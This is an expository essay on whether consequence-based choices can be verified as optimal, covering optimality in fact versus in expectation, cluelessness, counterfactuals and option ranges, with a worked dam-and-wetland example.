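# Whether an agent's consequence-based choices can be verified as optimal

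## What it would take to show that a choice was optimal

Consequentialism is a family of ethical theories on which the rightness of an act depends only on its consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* traces the classic version to Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick. On that version, an act is right if and only if it produces more good, net of bad, than any other act available to the agent at the time. Engineers, ministries and computer programs also choose this way outside ethics when they list some options, estimate the consequences of each, assign a value to each estimate and take the option with the highest value.

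An agent that chooses by consequences claims, in effect, that no other option would have led to a better future. Philosophers dispute whether anyone could check that claim. An act's consequences have no known end, and the consequences of the rejected options never occur. Part of the dispute comes from an ambiguity in the claim.

### Optimal in fact and optimal in expectation

An option is optimal in fact when its actual consequences, over all time, are at least as good as those that any other option would have had. It is optimal in expectation when it has the highest expected value by a stated set of probabilities. Expected value is an average over the possible outcomes of an act, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Feldman (2006), in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility*, gives the standard definition. If an act a has possible outcomes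 O₁ to Oₙ, V(O) is the value of an outcome and Pr(O | a) its probability given the act, then

EV(a) = V(O₁) × Pr(O₁ | a) + V(O₂) × Pr(O₂ | a) + … + V(Oₙ) × Pr(Oₙ | a)

Feldman points out that the name "expected value" is slightly misleading, because the value need not be an amount that anyone expects. A bet that pays either 100 or nothing on a fair coin toss has an expected value of 50, though it never pays 50.

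Feldman borrows a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson in which the choice that is optimal in expectation is not optimal in fact. Dr. Jill has a patient, John, and three treatments. Treatment B is sure to cure him, with some uncomfortable side effects, and is worth +75. One of treatments A and C would cure him completely (+100) and the other would kill him (−100), but she has no idea which is which. Leaving him untreated is worth −50. If she gives each possibility a probability of one half, A and C both have an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, so B is optimal in expectation. Many people would still want Jill as their doctor if she prescribed B, even though she knows that B is not optimal in fact, because one of the other two drugs would do better by 25 units.

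The entry *Consequentialism* (2020) in the *International Encyclopedia of Ethics* connects the two senses by treating the best actual outcome as the goal and the choice of the best expected outcome as the means to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related distinction between a criterion, which determines what makes a choice right, and a decision procedure, which an agent uses before choosing. It compares this to investing, where total return makes an investment good, but the best procedure may still be to buy an index fund.

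A claim that a choice was "optimal in expectation" is incomplete without a stated set of probabilities, because an option can be best by one set and not by another. One can compute expected values from the agent's own credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as probabilities, however foolish they are. One can also use the probabilities that the agent's evidence supports, which a careless agent may have missed. A third possibility, which Feldman discusses through the work of Graham Oddie and Peter Menzies, is to use objective chances, which hold whether or not anyone knows them.

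### Verifying, confirming and refuting

Verifying a claim means establishing it conclusively, from finite evidence or by proof. Confirming it means raising its probability without establishing it, and refuting it means establishing that it is false. Arguments about consequences often fail to distinguish these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a parent who tortures and kills his children. This could maximize the good, since the children might have grown up to be mass murderers. But they were at least as likely to cure serious diseases, and much more likely to lead ordinary, reasonably happy lives. Observers therefore have adequate grounds for thinking the act wrong without having traced all its effects. Those grounds strongly confirm that the act was wrong, but they do not verify it.

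The timing of the check also matters. In another of the encyclopedia's cases, Alice buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home, and the bus crashes in a freak accident and kills the runaway. Someone checking before the purchase would have looked at Alice's evidence (buses are safe, the child wanted to go home) and judged the ticket a sensible choice. Someone checking afterwards would also know about the death. The crash does not show that Alice misjudged her evidence, because the accident was still improbable given what she knew. It also does not quite prove that buying the ticket was suboptimal in fact. Everyone who discusses the story assumes that refusing would have turned out better, which is very likely, but nobody observed what would have happened if Alice had refused.

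### Moore's list

The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore set out what a complete check would involve in *Ethics in Relation to Conduct*, the fifth chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). By a person's duty Moore meant the one action, among all those possible, that will produce the greatest total good. To show that an action is a duty, he argued in §91, one must know:

1. the other conditions that will combine with the action to determine its effects;
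2. exactly what those effects will be, including every event that the action in any way affects throughout an infinite future;
3. how much value the action and all these effects have;
4. how they will alter the value of the Universe as a whole, taken together with everything else in it;
5. all of this again for every possible alternative.

One must then compare the totals and find that the chosen action comes out ahead. (Moore wanted a strictly greater total. Optimality as defined above allows ties, which makes the standard a little easier to meet and the list no shorter.)

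The fourth item rests on Moore's principle of organic unity, according to which the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts. A world that contains a crime and its punishment may be better than a world with the crime alone, even though the punishment adds pain. So an observer could value each effect of an action correctly, add the values correctly, and still be wrong about the value of the whole.

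Moore concluded that our causal knowledge alone is far too incomplete for anyone ever to be sure of having found a duty. Yet one section earlier he had said that judgements of duty could be "confirmed or refuted by an investigation of causes and effects". The two remarks are consistent if the earlier one is about what kind of evidence bears on such judgements and the later one is about whether anyone could ever gather all of it.

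Moore's list contains three separate obstacles, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

Because the future is unbounded, more consequences may follow after an observer stops counting, whatever the date, and they may be large enough to reverse the comparison so far. Moore thought that practical judgement has to assume that later consequences generally will not reverse it, and that someone still had to justify this assumption.

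The outcomes of rejected options are almost never observed. In PhilPapers' *Objective and Subjective Consequentialism*, Douglas Portmore describes an exception, in which a die lies under a cup with the six on top, hidden from the player. The player can pay six dollars to have the cup removed, and a six pays twelve. Paying is optimal in fact, but declining is optimal in expectation, since a one-in-six chance of twelve dollars is worth only two. A player who declines could still look under the cup afterwards and learn what paying would have won, because the die had settled before the choice. In most choices, the outcome of the rejected option has not yet happened when the agent chooses, and it never does, so the agent cannot check it afterwards.

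Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, thinks the problem is more fundamental than a lack of observations. Suppose a man helps an old lady across the street when he could have gone to the pub. His trip to the pub has no consequences, because it never took place. Read literally, "he did the act with the best consequences" is therefore trivially true, and so is "he did the act with the worst". A sensible version has to compare what happened with what would have happened had he taken the rejected option. Hájek doubts that there is a fact about what would have happened over the long run. If somebody would have tossed a coin after the man reached the pub, it is neither true that the coin would have landed heads nor true that it would have landed tails. Later history depends on a vast number of such chances, including which children people conceive and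 when. Determinism does not obviously help, because "he goes to the pub" does not specify the exact millisecond at which he walks in, and a difference of milliseconds may greatly change the centuries that follow.

Other philosophers reply that there is a fact about what would have happened, but we cannot know it. The difference matters a good deal for ethics because, if Hájek is right, most claims that an option was in fact optimal are not true. Someone hoping to verify such a claim faces much the same problem on either view, since a fact that nobody can know cannot serve as evidence. Claims about probability do not require such facts. We can ask how likely a coin was to land heads without supposing that there is a truth about how it would have landed.

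An agent may be unable to survey all its options. Moore observed that no one has ever tried to list every possible action in any particular case, and Feldman counts well over a million for a doctor who does nothing but prescribe. Options the agent never thinks of still count. In *Ethics in Relation to Conduct*, Moore treats an action as possible if no known cause would prevent it were the agent to think of it, since we say that people fail in their duty by neglecting to think of what they might have done. An agent that correctly ranks every option it has thought of has therefore found only the best of those. Moore considered this a humbler task than finding a duty, but enough for practical guidance if anyone could do it.

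### A dam and a wetland

Suppose an agent manages a river and must choose between building a dam and restoring a wetland. It puts all the benefits that matter, net of costs, on a single scale. It forecasts an expected 60 units from the dam over the next ten years and 50 from the wetland, so it builds the dam. Ten years later, the dam has yielded 55.

The dam produced 55 units, five less than forecast. Whether this counts against the forecast depends on how widely the agent spread its probabilities, which the two headline figures don't show. If the agent gave equal probability to every result between 40 and 80, then 55 is unsurprising. If it was nearly certain that the result would fall between 58 and 62, then 55 is strong evidence that something in its reasoning went wrong.

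The dam's measured 55 does not show that it kept half its lead over the wetland, or even that it was the better choice, because the wetland's 50 is a forecast by the same agent that was wrong about the dam. If the decade was unusually dry, the wetland might have suffered too. It might also have coped better than the dam and yielded 57, which would make the dam the worse option even over the ten years. We cannot tell which from the measurement at the dam without knowing more about how droughts affect wetlands.

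Suppose we grant that the wetland would have yielded exactly 50. The dam is then five units ahead at year ten. If silt builds up behind the dam, and the wetland would have been worth one unit a year more than the dam from then on, the lead is gone by year fifteen. Something in year forty might restore it. The comparison also leaves out options the agent never forecast, such as building a lower dam and keeping half the wetland, moving the houses off the flood plain, or waiting two years for better flow data.

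Refuting the claim that a choice was optimal is easier than verifying it in one respect, because a critic needs only one better option and can ignore the rest. But the critic still needs to know the total consequences of both the chosen option and the better one, and the consequences of the better one never happened. Dr. Jill can refute the claim that B is in fact optimal only because the example gives her the totals in advance.

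The claim that the dam was optimal in expectation rests on the agent's credences on the day of the choice, which put the dam ahead by 60 to 50 over the ten years. Nothing that happens later can change that, and anyone with access to the calculation can check the arithmetic. It is harder to check whether the evidence available that day supported those credences, though the 55 counts as one data point. The calculation also leaves out year eleven onwards, so even if it passed every check, it would establish optimality in expectation only over a decade.

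### Who does the checking

The agent's developers and the agent itself might both want to check its choice, but they have different evidence. The developers can see what the agent does and some of what follows. They can watch the dam go up and measure the 55 units. The agent has its own forecasts, including the one for the wetland, and it has them before it chooses, when a check could still change the choice. But those forecasts are what is in doubt, and neither the agent nor its developers can observe what restoring the wetland would have led to, because nobody restored it.

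Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, complains that writing on the safety of artificial intelligence often runs together an agent's intentions, its actions and the consequences of those actions. Developers who establish that the agent meant to maximize benefit along the river have learned something about its intentions, and nothing yet about the river. Jilk also notes strong limits on how well people, or the agent itself, can predict consequences from actions, and objects to words such as "guarantee" and "ensure" in this setting. (He uses "verification" for checking actions against rules and "validation" for judging them by consequences. In the sense defined earlier, one could ask for verification of either.)

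Philosophers have taken four broad positions on whether anyone can verify that a choice was optimal. The most pessimistic is that no one can know which act was best, because no one could foresee or reconstruct anything close to the total consequences of an act. Others hold that checking a limited stretch of consequences is enough, since later effects either fade or give no reason to prefer one option to another. A third position is that the check should assess the agent's estimate of the consequences, so that an agent chose well if its choice was good given its evidence, whatever happened next. Others argue that often no option is best even by that estimate, because the evidence doesn't determine a single set of probabilities and the ranking of the options changes from one reasonable set to another.

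## The view that no one can know which act was best

Pessimists about verification hold that nobody can know whether another option would in fact have led to a better future, however long people observe the results. James Lenman gave this view its best-known statement in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), where he used it as an objection to consequentialism. Much of his argument rests on the fact that tiny details of timing in human reproduction determine who is born.

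### The bandit's mercy

Lenman tells a story about a bandit in what is now southern Germany, a hundred years before the birth of Jesus. *Consequentialism and the Problem of Evil* (Craig, 2015) answers a reader's letter that gives the details. The bandit, Richard, has raided a village and killed everyone except a pregnant woman named Angie, whom he finds hiding in a house about to burn. He spares her on a whim, which seems to be the one decent thing he did that day. But Angie is a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler, so Hitler's victims died partly because Richard let her live.

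If Richard had killed Angie, her son Peter might have killed him in revenge, and Richard's widow might then have remarried. A hundred and fifteen generations later, that marriage might have produced Malcolm the Truly Appalling, who would have conquered the world and committed far worse crimes than Hitler's. In that case, Richard did well to spare Angie after all. *The Cluelessness Objection*, a chapter of an online guide to utilitarianism, has a shorter version in which a doctor saves a pregnant woman who turns out to be Hitler's ancestor, and the overall consequences are disastrous. That verdict is premature unless we can rule out that someone like Malcolm would have been born if she had died. We know some of what happened because she lived, but nobody has observed what would have happened otherwise.

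Philosophers call an act identity-affecting if it affects who is later born, as killing or sparing a pregnant woman obviously does. Derek Parfit argued that much more ordinary acts are identity-affecting too, and Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), traces how this happens when someone stops to help an old lady across the road. Both of them then reach every point on their way home at a different time than they otherwise would have. They hold up other people by a few seconds, and those people hold up others. Some of the people affected were going to conceive a child that day. A delay of a few seconds almost certainly changes which sperm fertilises the egg, so a different child is born. Whatever that child does that the other child would not have done is a consequence of stopping to help.

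These changes multiply. If each changed person has two children, then after twenty generations, or roughly five hundred years, the latest generation alone includes about a million changed people. Descendants who have children with each other lower this figure, and strangers whom they delay raise it. The effects that the helper foresaw are tiny by comparison. An MIT OpenCourseWare handout on Lenman's argument compares them to a drop in the ocean.

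According to the handout, Lenman next applies this to Hitler himself. Starting the Holocaust was a dramatically identity-affecting act. If only total consequences make an act wrong, then it is very nearly impossible to know whether Hitler acted wrongly. But it is not even nearly impossible to know this, so Lenman concludes that consequentialism is false. Several of his critics accept the argument's claim about what we can know but reject its conclusion about ethics.

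### Why later effects do not cancel

An agent could ignore the unforeseen effects of its actions if they were certain not to change how its options rank. Some philosophers think these effects die out with time. Others accept that they continue but expect the good and bad ones to cancel. Greaves argues that this second expectation rests on a mistake about probability.

The dam had a forecast lead of 10 units over the wetland. Suppose that the choice between them also has n later effects that nobody foresaw. Each effect adds 1 unit to the dam's lead or takes 1 away, with equal probability and independently of the others. Mathematicians call the running total of such steps a random walk. The total has an expected value of 0, but its typical size (its standard deviation) is √n, which grows without limit. The dam stays ahead as long as the total does not fall below −10. When n is large, the total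 closely follows a bell curve, so

probability that the lead survives ≈ Φ(10 / √n)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity comes out less than x standard deviations above its mean.

| Later effects (n) | Typical size of their sum (√n) | Probability that a lead of 10 survives |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.54 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.504 |

(The approximation counts a tie as half a survival. For 100 effects, the exact probability is 0.86 if a tie counts as survival and 0.82 if it does not.)

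With a million effects, the good and the bad typically differ by about a thousand units, a hundred times the dam's lead. The chance that they sum to within 10 units of zero is below one per cent. People understandably expect cancellation, because a thousand units is only a tenth of one per cent of a million and the average effect shrinks towards zero as the number of effects grows. But the ranking of the options depends on the total, which tends to move away from zero.

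The calculation assumes that effects come in separate pieces of equal size, that their values add up, that each is as likely to be good as bad, and that they are independent. Greaves presents the first assumption as a simplification, and none of the four is exactly true. In at least one respect, assuming independence makes cancellation look more likely than it is. A cruel person's acts tend to be bad, so one changed birth can move the total a long way in one direction. For effects to cancel, later ones would have to systematically undo earlier ones.

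The assumption of equal odds matters most. If each effect had a 51 per cent chance of favouring the dam, 10,000 of them would add 200 units to its lead on average, and the dam would keep its lead with a probability of about 0.98. But the agent would need some reason to believe that the odds favoured the dam, and if it has reason to think an effect more likely on one option than on another, that effect is no longer unforeseen.

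One reply in the MIT handout is that history may not work as Lenman supposes. Perhaps Hitler's birth was not necessary for the Holocaust, because the politics of the time would have produced somebody like him. If so, individual births matter less than the bandit story suggests. If they matter a hundred times less, so that each later effect has size 0.01, it takes 10,000 times as many effects for the odds of overturning the lead of 10 to reach the same level. If the number of changed people doubles every generation, that postpones the problem by about thirteen generations. The problem would disappear only if history corrected its course so well that the whole remaining difference stayed below 10 units permanently.

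Much the same goes for very large acts. Greaves reports that Tyler Cowen accepts cancellation as an answer to Lenman at least for "big" actions, and a lead of 10,000 units does survive a million later effects of size 1 almost for certain. It survives a hundred million with a probability of 0.84. Dale Dorsey, another critic of Lenman, finds it plausible that later effects balance out, though he grants that there is no evidence for it. Greaves disagrees with both of them. She concludes that for any pair of acts, nobody is ever justified in being much more than 50 per cent confident that one of them has the better total consequences. If the number of later effects really is vast, that seems right. (She doesn't find it very alarming, because an agent can still compare expected values.)

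### More options than anyone can survey

Suppose the world were going to end next week, so that later effects had no time to build up. Chappell, in *Option Ranges*, has an argument that would apply even then. (S. G. Chappell published the paper as Timothy Chappell.) It has five steps:

1. Every set of options is indefinitely large.
2. So no finite mind can know the result of comparing all the options in a set.
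3. So no finite mind can know that an act has the best consequences of all those available.
4. So no finite mind can apply the consequentialist standard of rightness.
5. So consequentialism is an empty theory.

Chappell supports the first step with what she calls the Denseness Claim, which says that between any two similar possibilities there is a third that is more like each of them than they are like each other. Even a paralysed man who can move only one finger has more than two options, because by moving it he might be starting a month of tapping out the *Iliad* in Morse code, or any number of other things. Likewise, building a dam is never a single option for an agent on a river, since the agent must choose a height, a place and a method, and nobody can say in advance that these details are irrelevant.

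The second step does not follow from the first alone. Infinitely many numbers lie between 0 and 1, yet algebra proves that x(1 − x) is largest at x = ½ without anyone having to try them all. Chappell considers a similar objection about finding the end of a line. She answers that we can prove whether a given point is the end of a line, but that there is no such proof for options. This is very plausible for real choices, but it means that the number of options alone does not prevent an agent from knowing which is best. The agent must also lack a rule for how value varies from one option to the next.

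John Skorupski offered Chappell a simpler counterexample. He argued that if a bomb in a building is about to explode, anyone moderately intelligent can see that the best option is to leave immediately. Chappell replies that we know leaving is right given our information, but we don't know it is best, because someone may have booby-trapped the exits or there may be a larger bomb outside.

Skorupski is surely right that the people in the building should leave. Chappell agrees, and her distinction between "right given our information" and "best" is the same as the distinction between optimality in expectation and optimality in fact. But her reply has little to do with the number of options, because a booby-trapped exit is an unknown consequence and would be just as much of a problem if there were only two. The number of options matters more when we ask which way of leaving was best. Even if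 we knew that every way of leaving was better than every way of staying, we would still not know which door it was best to use, how fast to go or whom to carry. People don't need to know this to decide to flee a bomb. But "leaving was optimal" is true only of a broad class of acts, and anyone who left did so in one particular way, which was probably not the best.

Another response is to aim for less than the best act. John O'Neill suggested to Chappell that a rational agent looks for the best option it can find in the time available, and the economist Herbert Simon proposed studying efficient procedures for finding good solutions instead of the best solutions themselves. Chappell objects that the agent must then also find the best time limit or the best amount to spend on computing. This is a fair objection to an agent that claims to have searched optimally. It doesn't apply to an agent that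 settles for Moore's humbler task and claims only that its choice was the best of the plans it compared, because that agent no longer claims its choice was optimal.

### Whether there is anything to know

Lenman and Greaves hold that one future really is better than the other, but that we cannot tell which. If Hájek is right that there is no fact about what a rejected option would have led to over the long run, then there is nothing to know. Someone who thinks there is an answer we cannot know may be 50 per cent confident that helping the old lady was better than going to the pub and 50 per cent confident that it was worse, whereas someone convinced by Hájek should give almost no credence to either claim.

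Greaves assumes that determinism is true and that a precise enough description of an act fixes the whole later course of history. Hájek answers that one man's arrival at a pub, even described to the millisecond, is a tiny part of the state of the world at that moment, and only the whole state together with the laws of nature would fix what comes next. A natural reply is to keep everything else as it actually was, as we do when we reason about bets. If you decline to bet on heads and the coin lands heads, people say that you would have won. Hájek responds that any act disturbs the surrounding electromagnetic field, and that the disturbance spreads at the speed of light, so very little of what comes later is strictly independent of the act. The problem with this response is that it also casts doubt on what people say about the bet.

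Several philosophers hold the opposite view, which Hájek calls counterfactism. They believe that for anything that might have happened, basic facts about the world determine exactly which complete world would have existed if it had. The idea goes back to the sixteenth-century theologian Luis de Molina and his followers, and Hájek counts John Hawthorne and Sarah Moss among its recent defenders. Hájek finds these facts incredible but takes the view seriously. Counterfactists can agree with him that it is laughable to announce which lottery ticket would have won if the man had gone to the pub, because they think nobody could know.

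Hájek then supposes, for the sake of argument, that the facts exist and that God reveals them to the man. If the man enters the pub 17 milliseconds after a certain second, a history full of saints and geniuses follows. If he enters at 18 milliseconds, tyrants dominate the future. The man still cannot act on this knowledge, because he can't control his arrival to the millisecond. Hájek calls this problem clumsiness. The man can choose to go to the pub, but that act is too vague to settle the future, so there may be no best total outcome for him to know. Going at exactly 17 milliseconds past might settle more, but "optimal choice" is the wrong description of an act he cannot choose.

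This does not undermine short-term and fairly coarse claims, as Hájek recognises. It may well be true that the old lady would have waited longer at the kerb if the man had gone to the pub. But to show that helping her was in fact optimal, one also has to add up the value of all the later consequences of each option.

### Very probably true and still not known

In *Debunking Objective Consequentialism*, Silva grants the optimist much more than the others do. He allows that the near-term results of a terrible act may be good evidence of its long-term results, so that a massacre very probably fails to maximize value in the long run. He argues that we still wouldn't know that it fails.

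Suppose you hold a ticket in a fair lottery with very long odds. The draw has taken place, and you correctly believe that your ticket lost, though you have not heard the result. Many philosophers say that you do not know it lost, even though this was overwhelmingly likely. Silva considers two conditions on knowledge that would explain this. Sensitivity requires that you would not still have held the belief by the same method if it had been false. Safety requires that you could not easily have been wrong. The lottery belief is not sensitive, because you would have reasoned from the same odds to the same conclusion if your ticket had won. It is also not safe, because your ticket would have won if a few numbered balls had fallen slightly differently.

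Sensitivity is so demanding that, as Silva notes, it would also rule out knowing that the sun will rise tomorrow, since someone who expects it to rise because it always has would still expect it to on the one morning when it didn't. So his argument depends mainly on safety. To connect safety with the consequences of acts, he describes a lottery in which people choose the numbers. Your ticket has ten digits, each between 1 and 5. Every day one participant picks the next digit and then the next participant, who hears the last digit and may react to it. There are nearly ten million possible results. You will almost certainly lose, but you would have won if a few people had chosen differently, so your belief that you will lose is not safe.

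Silva thinks the long-run results of acts are like this lottery. His example is the 2019 mass shooting in El Paso, Texas. Nearly everyone would say we know the gunman acted wrongly. If only total consequences matter, that belief is true only if some alternative would have led to a better future. But the shooting might have shifted opinion towards gun laws that prevented many more deaths, made people more likely to report someone dangerous, or changed who was later born. Each of these would have required only that some ordinary people make different decisions. Silva concludes that the belief could easily have been false and so is not knowledge, however probable it is.

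Much depends on what counts as "easily". Silva accepts that a radiologist who sees a hairline fracture on an X-ray can justifiably say that the bone is broken, despite a small chance of error in the image or in reading it. Arguably, it would take only a small change to produce a misleading image too. Silva would have to answer that things might have gone differently at vastly more points between an act and its remote results. That is true, but it seems more like a reason to lower the probability than to deny knowledge while leaving the probability high.

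Someone could also reply that knowledge in this strict sense is not worth having, and that an agent does well enough if its choice was very probably optimal. Silva's argument is compatible with this reply if high probability is enough for justified belief, though he favours theories that tie justification to knowledge. On Greaves's account, the reply fails because the probability is not high.

Silva discusses one possible way to avoid his objection, which is to count only the effects on people who already exist or who will exist whatever the agent does. The relevant future then ends when those people die, and most identity-affecting consequences no longer count. He says in a footnote that this does not avoid the objection, but elsewhere he says that it may avoid at least some of it. An agent that adopted this view would ignore nearly everyone who will ever live.

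### A true theory with unknowable verdicts

Many consequentialists accept that no one can know which act was best but deny that this affects whether their theory is true. Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, compares Lenman's argument with scepticism about the external world. Metaphysical realists believe that what the world is like doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. A sceptic points out that, if so, all our experiences might be misleading and we might know nothing about the world. Most philosophers don't give up realism for that reason. Dorsey argues that cluelessness should trouble consequentialists no more than scepticism troubles realists, and that anyone who rejects consequentialism because of it is in an awkward position.

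The comparison is imperfect because realists usually think we do know about tables and chairs, while a consequentialist who accepts Greaves's calculation has to agree that we don't know which acts have the best total consequences. A more limited version of Dorsey's point still holds, which is that nobody being able to find out whether a claim is true does not show that it is false.

Richard Yetter Chappell (not the Chappell who wrote *Option Ranges*) defends a similar view in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, a forum essay that shares its title with Lenman's paper. He argues that the question of what matters comes before the question of whether we can keep track of it. If the lives of people a thousand years from now matter, they still matter even if we cannot tell how to help them. Joe Slater, in *The Journal of Ethics* in 2026, also thinks that consequentialists can simply accept widespread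 ignorance about which acts are right, though he doubts that many people will find this satisfying.

Williamson (2022), in *On Cluelessness*, agrees that it is generally a poor objection to a moral principle that people cannot use it to guide their conduct. But he thinks cluelessness also creates a problem for consequentialism about knowledge, and Silva's paper contains an argument of that kind. People often support consequentialism on the grounds that it explains firm moral judgements, such as the judgement that massacres are wrong. If the theory is true, then by Silva's standards nobody is justified in making those judgements, so nobody can use them as evidence for it. A consequentialist could still rely on other support, including judgements about invented cases in which every consequence is stipulated.

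The ethical dispute does not settle whether anyone can check a choice. "The verdicts are true but unknowable" may be a good defence of a moral theory, but it implies that any attempt to verify that the dam was optimal must fail. Giving up consequentialism does not remove the difficulty either. Greaves points out that any plausible moral theory gives some weight to consequences, and Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, says that cluelessness potentially threatens non-consequentialist views too. And an agent that claims to have brought about the best future has made a claim about consequences, whatever theory of right and wrong its critics prefer.

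### Cases in which effects cannot spread

Slater's other response is to look for exceptions. The argument from cluelessness depends on effects that spread, so it does not apply to what he calls closed scenarios, cases described so that massive spreading is impossible. If such cases are possible, consequentialists can judge acts in them.

In one hypothetical case, two astronauts are out of contact with everyone, and their ship will fall into a star within the hour. One is in pain and the other has a single dose of painkiller. What they do will not affect who is born, and no record of it will survive. In the random walk, this means that n, the number of later effects, is small. If an act leads by 10 units and fewer than ten effects of size 1 can follow, the probability that it keeps its lead is exactly 1.

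This answers Lenman's argument within such a case, and most of Silva's, since few decisions remain that could change the result. It does not answer Chappell's argument, because the astronaut can still give the dose in indefinitely many ways. Hájek's doubts now concern only the next hour, but they may remain if chance affects how the patient responds.

Closed scenarios are also hard to use for checking anything. An observer on Earth who received a report of what the astronauts did would go home at a slightly different time, and the effects would begin to spread. So only the two astronauts on the ship could observe the result without spreading the effects further, and they have an hour. Everyone else has to rely on the description of the case, which includes the assumption that nothing else will follow.

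## The view that a limited stretch of consequences is enough

In Slater's closed scenarios, consequences stop within the hour. The consequences of most acts last longer, but an observer could still finish checking a choice if nothing after some date could change which option was best. Philosophers and planners have defended such cut-offs for different reasons. G. E. Moore and J. J. C. Smart thought that the effects of an act fade. Derek Shiller argues that chance makes the distant future about equally likely to be good or bad whichever option the agent takes. Planners in engineering and business usually give later value less weight, which lets them calculate how far ahead they need to forecast.

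### Moore's assumption and Smart's pond

Moore observed that nobody who reasons about consequences relies on a forecast of more than a few centuries, and that people usually think they have acted rationally if they have secured a balance of good over some years, months or days. He says in §93 of *Ethics in Relation to Conduct* that this habit depends on the assumption that later effects will probably not reverse that balance.

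Moore tentatively offers a reason for this assumption. The further events lie from an act, the more they depend on other circumstances, which are the same whichever option the agent takes. An act's effects are prominent in a small area at first, then become trifling as they spread. Most things of great value or disvalue are prominent, so the later differences may be too slight to outweigh an obvious difference at the start. Moore did not think he had proved this, and he says that without a proof we have "no rational ground" for claiming that one of two acts is even probably right.

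Smart, an Australian utilitarian, postulated that remote consequences soon approach zero, like the furthest ripples on a pond. He thought that rival theories needed this postulate too.

The comparison with ripples on a pond supports this view less than it seems to. A ripple gets lower as it spreads partly because the same energy is spread around a longer circle, and only friction and the bank remove any of that energy. Likewise, an action's effects may become more numerous as they become smaller, and then we would have to calculate their total to know whether it shrinks.

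Suppose the number of later effects doubles every generation. As in the random walk, each effect is as likely to favour one option as the other, independently of the rest. Suppose also that effects shrink by a factor s from one generation to the next. Generation k then has 2ᵏ effects of size sᵏ, and the variance of their sum (the square of its typical size) is

2ᵏ × (sᵏ)² = (2s²)ᵏ

The sum over all generations is finite only if 2s² is below 1, so s must be below about 0.71. If effects halve in size each generation, the later effects typically total about 1.4 units, and a lead of 10 units is almost certain to survive. If they shrink by only a quarter, their total grows without limit. Moore therefore needs effects to shrink by at least about 30 per cent a generation, but the effects of changed births do not seem to shrink at all, since a person born twenty generations later matters as much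 as one born next year.

Moore did not expect certainty even about the near future. In §94 of *Ethics in Relation to Conduct*, he compares ethical rules to the predictions of an engineer, who can say that a bridge will probably bear certain loads for a certain time. The engineer can't be certain that the builders followed the design or that no accident will happen. So even if the non-reversal assumption is true, checking a limited stretch of consequences would only confirm that a choice was optimal, not verify it.

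### Shiller's argument from chance

In *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*, Shiller thinks that changed births undermine Moore's reason but that Moore's conclusion is right anyway. Shiller's argument depends on chancy events, whose results the laws of nature leave open. If a coin toss is chancy, nothing about the world beforehand settles how the coin will land. In a world with many such events, an act closes off some futures and leaves many others open, each with its own probability.

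Shiller compares acts by how far they shift the probabilities of broad outcomes, such as whether there is a genocide in the next century. To calculate a shift, he adds up the sizes of the changes in the probabilities of all the outcomes and divides by two. Tossing a coin in a way that gives a 60 per cent chance of heads is therefore a shift of 0.1 from a fair toss. By his standard, buying a certain brand of cereal would have massive effects if it shifted the probability of genocide by 0.02, but not if it shifted it by 10⁻²⁰.

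The argument, slightly condensed, goes as follows:

1. Large random samples from a population tend to resemble the population.
2. The futures that an ordinary act leaves open are, in the features we care about, like a random sample of all the futures that were open before.
3. If chancy events are common, an act leaves open an enormous number of futures.
4. So the futures left open by one ordinary act and by its alternative contain nearly the same proportions of good and bad, because both resemble the population they came from.
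5. So the choice between the two acts hardly changes the probability of anything important in the distant future.

Shiller compares this to shuffling cards. Putting the three of diamonds on top of a deck before a fair shuffle doesn't affect which card is likely to be on top afterwards. When the bandit spared Angie, he may have raised the probability that Hitler himself would be born without raising the probability that someone just like him would be born.

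The claim about numbers is easy to support if chance is real. Shiller imagines a million societies, each with 10¹⁰ possible sets of social features and able to change them every year for 10,000 years. That makes 10 to the power of 100 billion possible social histories. But if every living person has one chancy event a month that sends history down one of two equally likely paths, the number of open futures passes that figure in about four years.

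However, a huge sample does not help if it is biased. A poll of ten million people is poor evidence about a country if they all live in one city. The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that an act's open futures are like a random sample. Shiller defends this claim by pointing out that an act affects the distant future only through coincidences with countless other events, much as the starting position of one die affects the final throw only through its collisions with the other dice in the cup. Later events could also redirect history as much as the act could. And any lasting bias would have to persist across very different histories, including some in which Rome never falls.

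He illustrates the effect of later events with two coins. One lands heads 98 per cent of the time and the other tails 98 per cent of the time. A player keeps tossing the same coin until it lands against its bias, then switches to the other. By the hundredth toss, the choice of starting coin makes almost no difference, since the probability of heads is about 50.8 per cent if the player started with the heads coin and 49.2 per cent if with the tails coin.

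This works because every switch is reversible. Suppose we add a rule that each tails has a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending the game for good. A player who starts with the tails coin can expect about 24 more tails than one who starts with the heads coin, nearly all of them early on. So after the first hundred tosses or so, the tails starter's game is permanently about 2.4 per cent less likely to still be going.

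Shiller accepts that some acts have irreversible effects, and he limits his conclusion to routine acts, which he thinks are unlikely to have any. The modified game suggests that this limit may not be enough. Choosing a starting coin is a routine act whose own effects fade quickly, but it leaves a permanent mark because it briefly changes the odds of something irreversible, as an extinction would be. A cereal purchase would change such odds only minutely, but the stakes could be enormous. Shiller's estimates allow for a future population of a few quintillion people. If a quintillion lives depended on an outcome, shifting its probability by one in 10¹⁷ would be worth ten lives, which equals the dam's entire lead if each unit of value is one life.

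The argument also requires chance to be part of the fundamental laws of nature. Shiller acknowledges this and says it remains unsettled whether any events are chancy in that sense. If determinism is true, a full description of an act and the state of the world leaves only one possible future, which is not a large sample. Someone who doesn't know which future that is may still have no reason to expect a better one from either option, but that concerns their evidence.

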